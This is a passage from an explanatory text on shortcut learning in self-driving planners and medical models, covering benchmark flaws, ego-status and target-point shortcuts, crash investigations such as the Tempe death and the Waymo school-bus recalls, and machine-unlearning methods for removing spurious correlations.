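De Haan and colleagues also proposed a way to find the true causes. If an observation consists of *n* separate factors, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They trained one network to act on any of these sets by hiding factors at random. They then either ran it with different sets and favoured those that earned the most reward, or asked an expert what to do in situations where the sets led to different actions. Both options need information beyond the recordings, which cannot in general distinguish a cause from something that only accompanies it.

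### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An *open-loop* test compares the model's planned path with a recorded drive. The recorded car follows the human driver's path whatever the model plans, so the test doesn't show where the model's mistakes would lead. In a *closed-loop* test, the model drives, and each action affects what happens next. The brake-light rule would score 99% in an open-loop test but hit the first obstacle in a closed-loop test.

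Open-loop tests remain popular because they use sensor data from real streets, but they can reward poor driving. *Driving on Memory* (2026) cites an extreme case from nuPlan, a planning benchmark, in which a planner scored highly by following the centre of a lane while largely ignoring moving road users. Closed-loop tests of research models usually take place in a simulator, where the camera images and the other drivers differ somewhat from real ones.

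The commands that planners usually receive, such as "turn left", can also make open-loop tests too easy. According to *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), datasets of real driving derive these commands from the path the expert later took, so the input already reveals part of the path that the planner is supposed to predict.

NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, falls between the two kinds of test. According to *S2Planner* (2026), its first version simulates the car along its planned path for four seconds while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. A planner can therefore lose points for hitting a recorded car, but that car never brakes or swerves in response. NAVSIM also leaves out scenes that a planner could nearly solve by continuing at a constant velocity. Other recent simulators, such as HUGSIM, combine realistic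 images with a full closed loop.

None of these tests gives a crash rate for real roads. Designers often put dangerous situations into simulated routes deliberately, so a figure such as one collision per kilometre is useful only for comparing models on the same routes. Such comparisons can still show that a particular model depends on a particular input, but finding out how often this dependence would injure anyone is a matter for crash investigations and tests of production cars. A good result also applies only to the recorded or scripted situations.

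### Steering at the next target point

Many researchers use the CARLA driving simulator for closed-loop tests. By 2023, leading models completed most of their routes there. This was surprising because they had learned from recordings of good driving, with little practice in recovering from mistakes, so small steering errors should have accumulated until the car left its lane. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) traced part of this success to a shortcut.

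The models received their directions as *target points*, map locations in the middle of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. Jaeger and colleagues retrained TransFuser, a planner, with either target points or plain commands such as "turn right". They then changed the target-point version in two steps.

| Version of TransFuser | Route completed | Driving score | Collisions with static objects per km |
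|---|---|---|---|
| Plain commands | 56% | 32 | not given |
| Plain commands, augmented data | 54% | 35 | not given |
| Target points | 84% | 39 | 1.04 |
| Target points, new decoder | 93% | 43 | 0.55 |
| Target points, new decoder, augmented data | 90% | 49 | 0.10 |

The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. Each figure is an average over three trained copies of the model, each tested three times. Driving scores varied by up to nine points between copies, so scores that are close together are hard to tell apart. The gap between 56% and 84% is large by comparison.

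To find the reason for the gap, the researchers forced the car out of its lane. The planned path then bent towards the next target point. The expert's path in the training data always passes through these points, so a model can match the recordings by steering towards the nearest one. This also brings a straying car back to the middle of the lane, but it makes the car cut the turn when the next point lies beyond a bend. In the paper's examples, two different planners steered into the opposing lane.

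TransFuser also predicts a map of the road as a side task, and in one of these failures the map was quite accurate. The model encoded the bend but did not use it to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suspected that the cause was a step that averages the image features over the whole scene before the decoder turns them into a path, since averaging discards where things are. They replaced this step with a transformer decoder, which preserves position, and static collisions fell by about half. They then added training images from a second camera, which they shifted and rotated at random, and recalculated the correct path for each view. This trained the model to return to its lane, and the collision rate fell to 0.10 per kilometre.

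In CARLA, static objects such as poles stand only outside the lanes, so these collisions mostly indicate how often the car left the road. The tenfold fall is good evidence that the changes improved steering in the simulator, but it does not show that the model stopped using target points, since the final version still received them. Simply removing the target points would not have been a good correction. The versions given plain commands instead could not use the shortcut, but they completed little more than half of each route.

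The paper also identified a habit that was protective. The expert drove at one of four set speeds, but TransFuser often planned a speed in between, which made the car slow down when the situation was unclear. When the researchers tried a version that predicts path and speed separately and always chooses the most likely speed, collisions with vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre. Averaging the possible speeds, weighted by the model's confidence in each, lowered the rate to 0.83. A developer who removes an unintended behaviour therefore needs to check what other effects it had.

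### Planning from the car's own motion

*Ego status* is the motion of the car that the model controls, such as its speed, acceleration and rate of turn. It is a legitimate input because a faster car takes longer to stop. It becomes a shortcut when the planner continues the current motion and makes little use of the cameras.

The first strong sign that a planner could score well without sensing the road came from nuScenes, a collection of real drives that became the usual open-loop test. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a small network that received the car's past path and motion but no camera or laser data. It performed about as well as planners with full perception, and reduced the average distance error by about 20%. However, the past path came from a human driver, so it might have contained part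 of the answer.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the past path from the inputs and kept only the speed, acceleration, turning angle and driving command. They compared this network, Ego-MLP, with two camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD, and scored all three with the same program. The distance error is the average gap between the planned and recorded positions over the next three seconds. Li and colleagues also introduced a measure of the share of planned paths that cross a kerb or other road boundary.

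| Planner | Distance error | Collisions | Kerb crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue straight at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, cameras without ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, cameras with ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras without ego status | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, cameras with ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |

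On the two older measures, Ego-MLP, a network without cameras, matched the best camera-based planners, and VAD without ego status did no better than always driving straight on. Kerb crossings separate the planners more clearly. Even without ego status, UniAD did better than Ego-MLP on this measure, so the cameras were contributing something that the older measures did not capture.

These comparisons show that a planner can do well on nuScenes without using its cameras, but a planner might still use them. Li and colleagues therefore altered the inputs of a trained VAD model whose planner received ego status. The detection score in the last column rates how well the model found objects, out of 100.

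| Change to VAD's input | Distance error | Collisions | Kerb crossings | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% | 45.5 |
| Simulated rain on the images | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 2.89% | 29.1 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% | 0.0 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% | 45.5 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% | 45.5 |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% | 45.5 |

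With blank images, perception failed completely, yet the planned path moved only nine centimetres further from the human's on average. Li and colleagues describe planning as largely unaffected, which is fair for the distance error but understates the change in the other measures. Collisions rose by almost two thirds and kerb crossings by half, so the model did make some use of its cameras.

The large errors after a change of speed are weaker evidence of a shortcut. A good planner should also choose a different path if its speedometer reading changed, and the test compares that path with one that a human drove at the true speed. The evidence against VAD is that it responds strongly to speed but weakly to the loss of all vision. The row for zero speed also shows a flaw in the kerb measure, because the model received the best kerb score in the table by planning to stay almost still.

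Much of the problem lies in the data. The car is driving straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes, where continuing the current motion is usually right. When Li and colleagues added a map-reading task to a simple planner of their own, its overall collision rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%, but its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Turns made up only 13% of the evaluation scenes, so the average hid the improvement, just as average accuracy on Waterbirds hides low accuracy on the worst group.

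Choosing a planner by a single measure can also be dangerous. UniAD's final step, which moves the planned path away from other road users, reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised kerb crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) concludes from the work of Li and colleagues that a low open-loop error reveals little about whether a planner reasons about the scene.

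### Separating sight from speed

Researchers disagree about the main source of the ego-status shortcut. Li and colleagues emphasised the dataset and the metrics. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, blame the design of the models, which mix ego status into the scene representation early and so make it easy for the planner to neglect the visual evidence.

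Their planner, AdaptiveAD, has two branches that each propose a plan. One builds its view of the scene from the cameras without ego status, while the other uses ego status. A later module combines the two, weighting them according to the scene. The branch without ego status tends to blur moving objects, so during training it learns to imitate some of the other branch's features. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that information about the car's motion could leak back this way, but argue that the amount is negligible.

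On nuScenes, AdaptiveAD had a distance error of 0.47 metres and a collision rate of 0.12%, compared with 0.61 metres and 0.28% for the team's own reimplementation of VAD. When the speed reading was set to zero, AdaptiveAD's error rose to 4.08 metres and VAD's to 5.54. AdaptiveAD was still the better planner, but the errors grew by similar factors, 8.7 and 9.1. Halving the speed reading increased both errors about fivefold. AdaptiveAD was much more robust only to an unrealistic reading of 100 metres per second, which increased its error elevenfold and VAD's more than twentyfold.

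Other kinds of test gave similar results. On NAVSIM, setting the speed to zero reduced AdaptiveAD's score from 86.4 to 61.4 and VAD's from 81.2 to 51.5. In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark built on CARLA, AdaptiveAD's success rate fell from 19.2% to 5.8% and VAD's from 16.9% to 3.5%. Because these tests changed only the speed, they do not measure how much more AdaptiveAD relies on its cameras. Blanking the images would test this more directly.

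AdaptiveAD had a very low open-loop error but completed fewer than one in five of the closed-loop tasks, even with correct speed readings. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, attribute this kind of gap mainly to causal confusion, which they trace to training on the expert's recorded path. Human paths contain small deviations that nothing in the scene explains, and a model that imitates them may link them to irrelevant cues. Huang and colleagues instead trained a planner largely on lane centres and the predicted movements of other road users, and report a mean success rate of 48.6% on Bench2Drive.

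That is a large improvement, but it doesn't prove their diagnosis. Lane centres also teach a car to stay in its lane, which would help a planner whose real problem was accumulating small steering errors. The dataset, the architecture and the expert's path may all contribute, and these experiments don't measure how much each does.

### Removing irrelevant road users

Forecasting models can depend on irrelevant road users. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested this on Waymo's public dataset of recorded traffic. The tested models take road users' tracks and a detailed map as input rather than camera images, so a researcher can delete a car without leaving image artifacts.

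Five people watched each scene and marked every road user who might influence the self-driving car. The researchers counted a road user as relevant if any of the five had marked it. Even on this generous rule, only 13% were relevant on average. They then deleted all the others. If *X* is the original scene, Δ*X* the deletion and *f* the model, a robust forecast of the car's path should satisfy

*f*(*X* + Δ*X*) = *f*(*X*)

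Each model proposed six possible paths, and the error was the average distance between the path the car really took and the closest of the six. For MultiPath++, one of the models, the mean error rose from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, or about 5%. This small rise conceals larger changes in both directions, because the error fell in 43% of scenes. Roelofs and colleagues therefore averaged the size of the change in each scene and ignored its direction:

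average absolute change = (1/*n*) Σ |error after deletion − error before deletion|

For MultiPath++, this change was 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original error. Across the models, it ranged from 25% to 38%. The paper's summary gives this as a relative change in the error measure, which a reader could easily mistake for a rise in error of that size. Most forecasts hardly changed, but in a small minority of scenes the error changed by more than a metre, and sometimes by as much as eight metres.

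Some of this sensitivity may not come from spurious correlations. Deleting 87% of road users leaves an unusually empty street, and a model may do badly there because it has seen few such scenes. When the researchers deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change over all models was 0.051 metres, compared with 0.145 metres when they deleted the relevant ones. So the models distinguished between the two groups to some extent. But some forecasts broke the rules of the road layout after the deletion, which suggests that the models had been using other vehicles to work out where the road was, even though they had a map.

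The labels are also open to question. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) objects that people judged road users one at a time, while the test removes them in groups, and a group can matter even if no single member does. For example, labellers were instructed to mark only the car directly ahead in a queue of five. If the other four vanish, a sensible forecaster might expect the queue to move off.

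Roelofs and colleagues found that randomly dropping stationary road users from training scenes helped a little. It reduced the average change in a version of MultiPath++ from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and improved accuracy. They concluded that such models may not be reliable enough on their own and that a safe system needs other components that do not rely on learning. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) reports the same weakness in later models and adds a separate network designed to identify the relevant road users and suppress information from the rest. *ControlledShifts* (2026) uses the labels to build a harder test, in which models are trained on ordinary scenes and tested on the busiest 15% with the background road users removed.

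The opposite test, which removes something that ought to matter, is harder to interpret. Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, trained a model on real driving video to predict whether the driver would go or stop. In scenes where the driver stopped, they removed one vehicle or pedestrian at a time and identified the cause as the one whose removal most increased the prediction of "go". The method picked out the right road user in 93% of test frames with congestion but only 36% of those with a crossing pedestrian. The model may have been using something other than the pedestrian to predict the stop, or the edited video may have misled it. The paper also describes a car waiting behind another at a red light. The car in front is a real cause of the stop, but removing it should not make the driver go, because the light is still red, so a tester who expected the prediction to change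 would fail a correct model.

### Driving models that explain their decisions

Some developers hope that language will make driving models less dependent on shortcuts. A *vision-language model* takes in images and text and produces text, so it can describe a scene and give reasons before it chooses an action. In *counterfactual reasoning*, a popular technique, the model predicts what would have happened if something had been different.

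Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested whether reasoning about what would have prevented an accident improves a model's grasp of causes. Using accident videos, they trained two versions of each of five small, openly available models with roughly one to seven billion parameters. Both versions described the accident and then chose to stop, slow down or keep going, but only one wrote out what would have prevented the accident before choosing.

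The extra reasoning made the models more cautious. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was affected most. Its share of correct answers rose from 22% to 46% when the right action was to stop, but fell from 59% to 45% when it was to keep going. On videos without accidents, it wrongly chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, compared with 25% for the version without the extra reasoning. Further training with reinforcement learning did not remove the difference.

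Oh and Lee hid different parts of the video just before the collision to test whether the models based their decisions on the cause of the accident. People changed their decisions mostly when the cause was hidden. Hiding the cause changed the decision of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with counterfactual reasoning in 52% of cases, compared with 55% for an irrelevant object and 52% for a random piece of background. Without the reasoning, all three figures were about 46%. One of the five models, InternVL2-2B, responded more to the cause, but by at most five percentage points. Maps of the models' visual attention also looked much the same with and without the reasoning.

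Oh and Lee interpret the reasoning as a linguistic shortcut that shifts the model towards cautious answers. Their results support the claim that the reasoning did not direct these models to the visual cause. The nature of the shortcut is less clear, because a model that changes its answer about half the time after any edit may be unstable rather than dependent on a particular cue. Oh and Lee also tested whether words about danger caused the shift by inserting either alarming or neutral text into ordinary driving videos. The models with counterfactual reasoning braked more often after the neutral text, so a simple association between alarming words and braking cannot explain the shift. Larger or specialised driving models may behave differently.

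The caution also appeared when the models planned a path. In scenes where the real car moved at least half a metre sideways, a model without counterfactual training planned such a movement 19% of the time, and a model with it only 6%. Oh and Lee note that a model that rarely plans sideways movements could still score well on nuScenes, where most recorded paths are straight.

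## Field records and the size of the stakes

Audits and simulations can show that a model relies on a shortcut. Crash investigations and recalls show what happened to people on the road, but they rarely establish what a model had learned. To trace an injury to a learned shortcut, an investigator would have to show that a trained component made the error, that its training data contained the spurious correlation, that changing only the cue changes the output, and that the right output would have prevented the injury. None of the investigations below showed all four, so none confirms that a learned shortcut caused an injury. Some found other causes, and others leave the question open. The audits of medical models can't confirm that a shortcut caused an injury either, because they did not follow patients.

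### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that Uber had designed the system to associate pedestrians with crosswalks, so this was not an association the system had learned. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system classified each object, gave it a goal typical of its class, and predicted its path from that goal and its past positions. A vehicle's goal, for example, was usually to continue along its lane, but the system gave no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk.

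The system could still have predicted from the woman's movement that she would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did. Each time it changed her classification, it also discarded her past positions.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
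| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle or unknown, alternating | alternating |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. By the end of the delay, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and it was designed not to brake hard just to soften an impact. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors.

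If a learned shortcut contributed, it probably did so by making the classification unstable. A classifier trained on few examples of people pushing bicycles along open roads might behave this way. But the timeline records only the classifier's outputs, and an unusual outline could also produce unstable classifications without any shortcut. Uber later changed the system to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, a fix that did not require knowing why the classification had been unstable.

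### Reflective clothing and emergency braking

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, ran the closest thing to a shortcut test on production cars. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road in the dark. They varied its clothing and the street lighting, and measured how much speed each car lost before impact. The Subaru Forester hit the mannequin in only one of 53 trials. The other two cars did much worse, as these results with low-beam headlights show.

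| Car and street lighting | Black clothing | Black with reflective strips | Reflective jacket | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 0% | 53% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 0% | 62% | 32% |

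Under the brighter street lighting, both cars slowed for the mannequin in black, but neither slowed when it wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints. Each figure comes from at most six trials, but a complete lack of response at every light level is unlikely to be chance. The strips therefore affected the braking, though the test can't show why. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered separate bright pieces instead of a human form, but they could not determine whether the fault lay in the hardware or the detection algorithms.

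A narrow official test may have contributed. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) notes that the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating for night-time performance in a test where the mannequins always wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard mannequins may encourage carmakers to design for them. A system that recognised pedestrians by features peculiar to the mannequins would be using a shortcut, but nobody has shown that the CR-V does this.

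Road workers don't usually wear strips on black clothing, so the result might not have applied to their gear. *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), from the American motoring association AAA, tested four newer cars with a mannequin in the high-visibility clothing they do wear. By day, the cars avoided the mannequin 95% of the time. At night, the clothing's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Even so, the overall share of collisions avoided at night was 60%, up from 0% in AAA's 2019 tests.

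### Recalls and investigations in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent case concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Some of its cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo's recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, traces this to two parts of the software that worked badly together (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The cars had long had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. After a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend, it sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car moved off. The filing lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and does not mention a spurious cue.

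Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, again passed a school bus that was picking up children, but this time a human had given it the wrong answer. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on, and the assistant replied "No". A simple count of cars passing school buses would not distinguish this incident from the earlier ones.

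In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The later incidents show why a developer's statement that an update has removed a behaviour needs checking in the field, although, as the Austin case shows, they do not prove that the original fault survived.

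Other recalls followed mistakes in unusual road conditions. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because some had driven into flooded roads. According to NHTSA (2026), the cars may slow down for standing water on higher-speed roads and then drive into it. As an interim measure, Waymo updated its maps and restricted driving in bad weather, which keeps cars away from floods whether or not they can recognise them. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* covers another recall, issued after cars had driven past signs marking closed ramps. A model that used ordinary road layout to decide where it could drive might make both mistakes, but so might one trained on too few examples of floods and closures, or one with a badly written rule.

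Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes nine crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), one of which killed a pedestrian. Glare, fog or dust impaired the cameras, and the system failed to warn the driver in time. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. FSD might rely too heavily on the car's own speed, like the planner that Li and colleagues tested, but an outside observer could not distinguish this from the failure of a separate program for detecting poor visibility.

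Several fatal crashes involved stopped vehicles. NTSB (2026) investigated two crashes in 2024 in which cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, failed to stop for stationary vehicles, and concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system had contributed to both. Lambert (2026) reports a similar pattern with openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software. The five openpilot crashes under investigation by NHTSA killed three people and injured eleven others. The pattern is a good reason to run controlled tests with stopped vehicles, but it doesn't identify a cue that caused the software to fail.

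### Why incident reports seldom reveal the cause

Road safety records classify crashes by what the vehicle did. In a presentation for NHTSA, Espeland (2026) covered 1,493 crashes over four years, all involving an automated driving system that had been active in the 30 seconds beforehand. The analysts sorted the crashes by type and by the car's movement just before impact, and made no claims about safety. When NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, another robotaxi developer, it likewise described what the cars did in videos of the crashes, such as changing lanes into other vehicles. A shortcut in the model, an error in the map or a faulty rule could each cause such a lane change.

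To distinguish these causes, an investigator would need the recorded sensor data, the exact software version and a way to rerun the scene with one thing changed, and information about the training data would help. The manufacturer holds most of this, if anyone has kept it. Sometimes the manufacturer doesn't know about the crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites the NTSB's finding that Ford learned of one fatal BlueCruise crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when investigators called after a month. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, so NHTSA suspects the crash count is too low. Regulators also have little need to find a learned cause before they act, since unsafe behaviour is reason enough for a recall.

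Missed diagnoses by medical software are also hard to report, because the program runs normally even when its answer is wrong. Before anyone can write a useful report, somebody must discover that the patient was ill all along, find out what the software said about the old image, and suspect the software rather than the doctor who also read it. Even then, the report describes one patient, whereas a shortcut is a pattern across many. Someone reading about a single missed pneumothorax could not tell whether the model was misled by the absence of a chest drain or the collapse was simply hard to see. The small number of known injuries is therefore weak evidence that shortcuts are harmless.

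### Why medicine and driving raise the stakes

In most hospitals and in supervised cars, a person can overrule the model, but this protects patients and road users only if that person keeps checking its output. The NTSB found that an attentive operator in the Tempe crash would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. It called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. A doctor who has seen a program give hundreds of correct answers may likewise look less carefully at an image it marks as normal, although the crash findings do not show how often this happens in hospitals. A shortcut is particularly likely to encourage misplaced trust because it gives the right answer in all the common cases.

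Driving allows far less time to correct an error than medical imaging does. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts Uber's car about 50 metres from the woman 2.6 seconds before impact. Ignoring any delay in the brakes, stopping within the system's limits would have taken about 42 metres, so a correct prediction at that moment could have saved her. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and needed about 40 to stop. A doctor has far longer to reconsider an X-ray, but may have no reason to do so until the patient returns with worse symptoms, perhaps months later. Meanwhile, the model keeps making the same error with other patients.

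Copies of a model also share their mistakes. Human drivers each decide separately whether to pass a school bus, as the drivers of five other vehicles did in Austin that morning. When NHTSA first looked into a Waymo car that had passed a school bus, it reasoned that similar incidents had probably occurred, because the same system was driving about two million miles a week. Shared errors also weaken second opinions. Two doctors who each miss 10% of cases independently will both miss only 1%, but two hospitals that run the same model on the same images will miss the same 10%. The advantage of shared software is that a good correction reaches every copy quickly, as Waymo's update did in under two weeks, but a bad correction spreads just as fast.

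A system can perform well on average and still perform poorly where people most need protection. Waymo says that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, based on its own data from 170 million miles. Even if that is right, the figure barely reflects how the cars handle floods or school buses, which make up a tiny share of those miles. IIHS found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes a negligible difference on dark roads. More than 75% of pedestrian deaths happen after dark, according to *AAA*, AASHTO Journal's news summary of the AAA tests.

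### How a small average fall becomes missed patients

The following numbers are invented. A group of ten hospitals sees 2,000 patients a year with a disease, and 100 of them belong to a subgroup in which a useful shortcut is absent. The hospitals replace their model with an update that relies more on the shortcut. *Sensitivity* means the true-positive rate.

| Sick patients (invented counts) | Number a year | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Missed before | Missed after |
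|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut present | 1,900 | 90% | 91% | 190 | 171 |
| Shortcut absent | 100 | 90% | 50% | 10 | 50 |
| All | 2,000 | 90% | 88.95% | 200 | 221 |

The average sensitivity is each group's sensitivity weighted by its share of the sick patients:

0.95 × 91% + 0.05 × 50% = 88.95%

It falls by about one percentage point, which many developers would accept in exchange for another improvement. Each year the model misses 40 more patients in the subgroup and finds 19 more in the larger group. The total number of missed patients therefore rises by 21, which understates the harm to the subgroup.

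A test on 200 sick patients would probably not reveal the change. The model would be expected to detect two fewer patients overall, but chance could easily move the result by eight in either direction. Only about ten of the 200 would belong to the subgroup. To measure a sensitivity near 50% in the subgroup to within ten percentage points, the developer would need about 96 of its sick patients, nearly all those the ten hospitals see in a year.

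The hospitals probably wouldn't notice by themselves either. At each one, the model would miss five subgroup patients a year instead of one, and those five might be spread across several departments. If 50 such hospital groups used the same update, the model would miss 2,000 more subgroup patients a year.

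## Unlearning experiments on standard image datasets

A correction meant to remove a shortcut is also a model update and can do the same kind of harm. However, researchers have mostly tested unlearning on public photo collections, where mistakes harm nobody and the spurious attribute is already known.

### How the unlearning methods work

Aylapuram and colleagues compared retraining with four methods that need less computation. In the formulas below, D_f is the forget set, D_r the retain set, θ the model's parameters and L the training loss.

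Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. Each step shifts the parameters to raise the loss there, while still lowering it on the retain set:

θ_new = θ + η ∇[L(D_f; θ) − α L(D_r; θ)]

Here η is the step size, and α, which Aylapuram and colleagues set to 1, is the weight on the retain set. The usual loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the right label. This loss has no upper limit, rising from 0.01 at *p* = 0.99 to 4.6 at *p* = 0.01 and 9.2 at *p* = 0.0001. The update therefore keeps pushing the model towards more confident mistakes, even though a retrained model might still get many of the forgotten images right.

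LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, restricts how the model can change. The developer freezes a weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB

If *W* is 512 by 512, it has 262,144 weights, while a rank-8 adapter has only 8,192. The developer trains *A* and *B* to minimise L(D_r) − β L(D_f). When α and β are both 1, this is the same objective as in gradient ascent. Since *W* never changes, removing the adapter restores the biased model.

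SCRUB uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. In the original version, proposed by Kurmanji and colleagues in 2023, the teacher is the model that needs correcting. The student learns to match the teacher's predicted probabilities on the retain set and to depart from them on the forget set. The distance between the two on an image *x* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

d(x) = Σ p_teacher(y | x) log [p_teacher(y | x) / p_student(y | x)]

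with the sum running over the possible labels *y*.

Aylapuram and colleagues changed the teacher to a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. This is a strange choice because that model is already the goal of unlearning, so anyone who has it doesn't need a student. Worse, the student still learns to disagree with the teacher on the forget set, which pushes it away from the model it is supposed to approximate.

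Fast Model Debiasing (FMD) comes from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning*. It starts from pairs of examples that differ, ideally, only in the spurious attribute. The model's bias *B* is the average difference in its predictions within a pair. An *influence function* then estimates, without retraining, how much each training example *z* contributed to that bias:

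I(z) = −∇B(θ) H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ)

*H*, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Roughly speaking, H⁻¹∇L(z; θ) is how far the parameters would move if *z* were dropped, and ∇B(θ) converts that movement into a change in bias. The developer picks the *K* most harmful examples and removes their estimated effect in one step:

θ_new = θ + Σ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_k; θ)

If the training data are no longer available, the developer can use the pairs instead. With *c* as the original example and *c̄* as its counterfactual, the update becomes

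θ_new = θ + Σ H⁻¹ [∇L(c; θ) − ∇L(c̄; θ)]

which moves the model roughly as if it had been trained on the counterfactuals instead of the originals. Chen and colleagues changed only the last layer in their main experiments.

The researchers tested FMD on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and gender was the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.4% to 87.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 93.4%. The correction took 191 seconds, compared with about eight hours for a competing method that retrains the whole model. Nobody can change only the gender in a photograph, so the researchers paired pictures of different people who matched on other attributes. They took these pairs from the test set, which may have given FMD an advantage over methods that saw only the training data.

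### Corrections guided by group labels

A developer who knows the spurious attribute doesn't have to unlearn anything, and methods built on that knowledge are the natural standard of comparison. GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, changes the aim of training from the average loss to the loss in the worst group:

min over θ of [max over groups g of the average loss in g]

Training therefore concentrates on whichever combination of label and attribute the model currently performs worst on. The method needs a group label for every training image and is applied during training rather than as a post-hoc correction.

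Last-layer retraining, known as DFR (deep feature reweighting), requires much less computation. It relies on the finding that a biased network usually learns the relevant features too but gives them too little weight. The developer replaces only the network's last layer, training the new one on a small dataset with balanced groups. The features that encode the background remain in the network, and only their weights change.

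Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, went further and changed a single weight for a given spurious feature. They copy the model and train a new last layer on the copy to recognise the spurious attribute, such as water in the background. They then score each connection in that layer by its activations and gradients, to find the one most important for the attribute. In the original model, they replace the corresponding weight *w* with

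−(‖**w**‖² − *w*² + 1) / *w*

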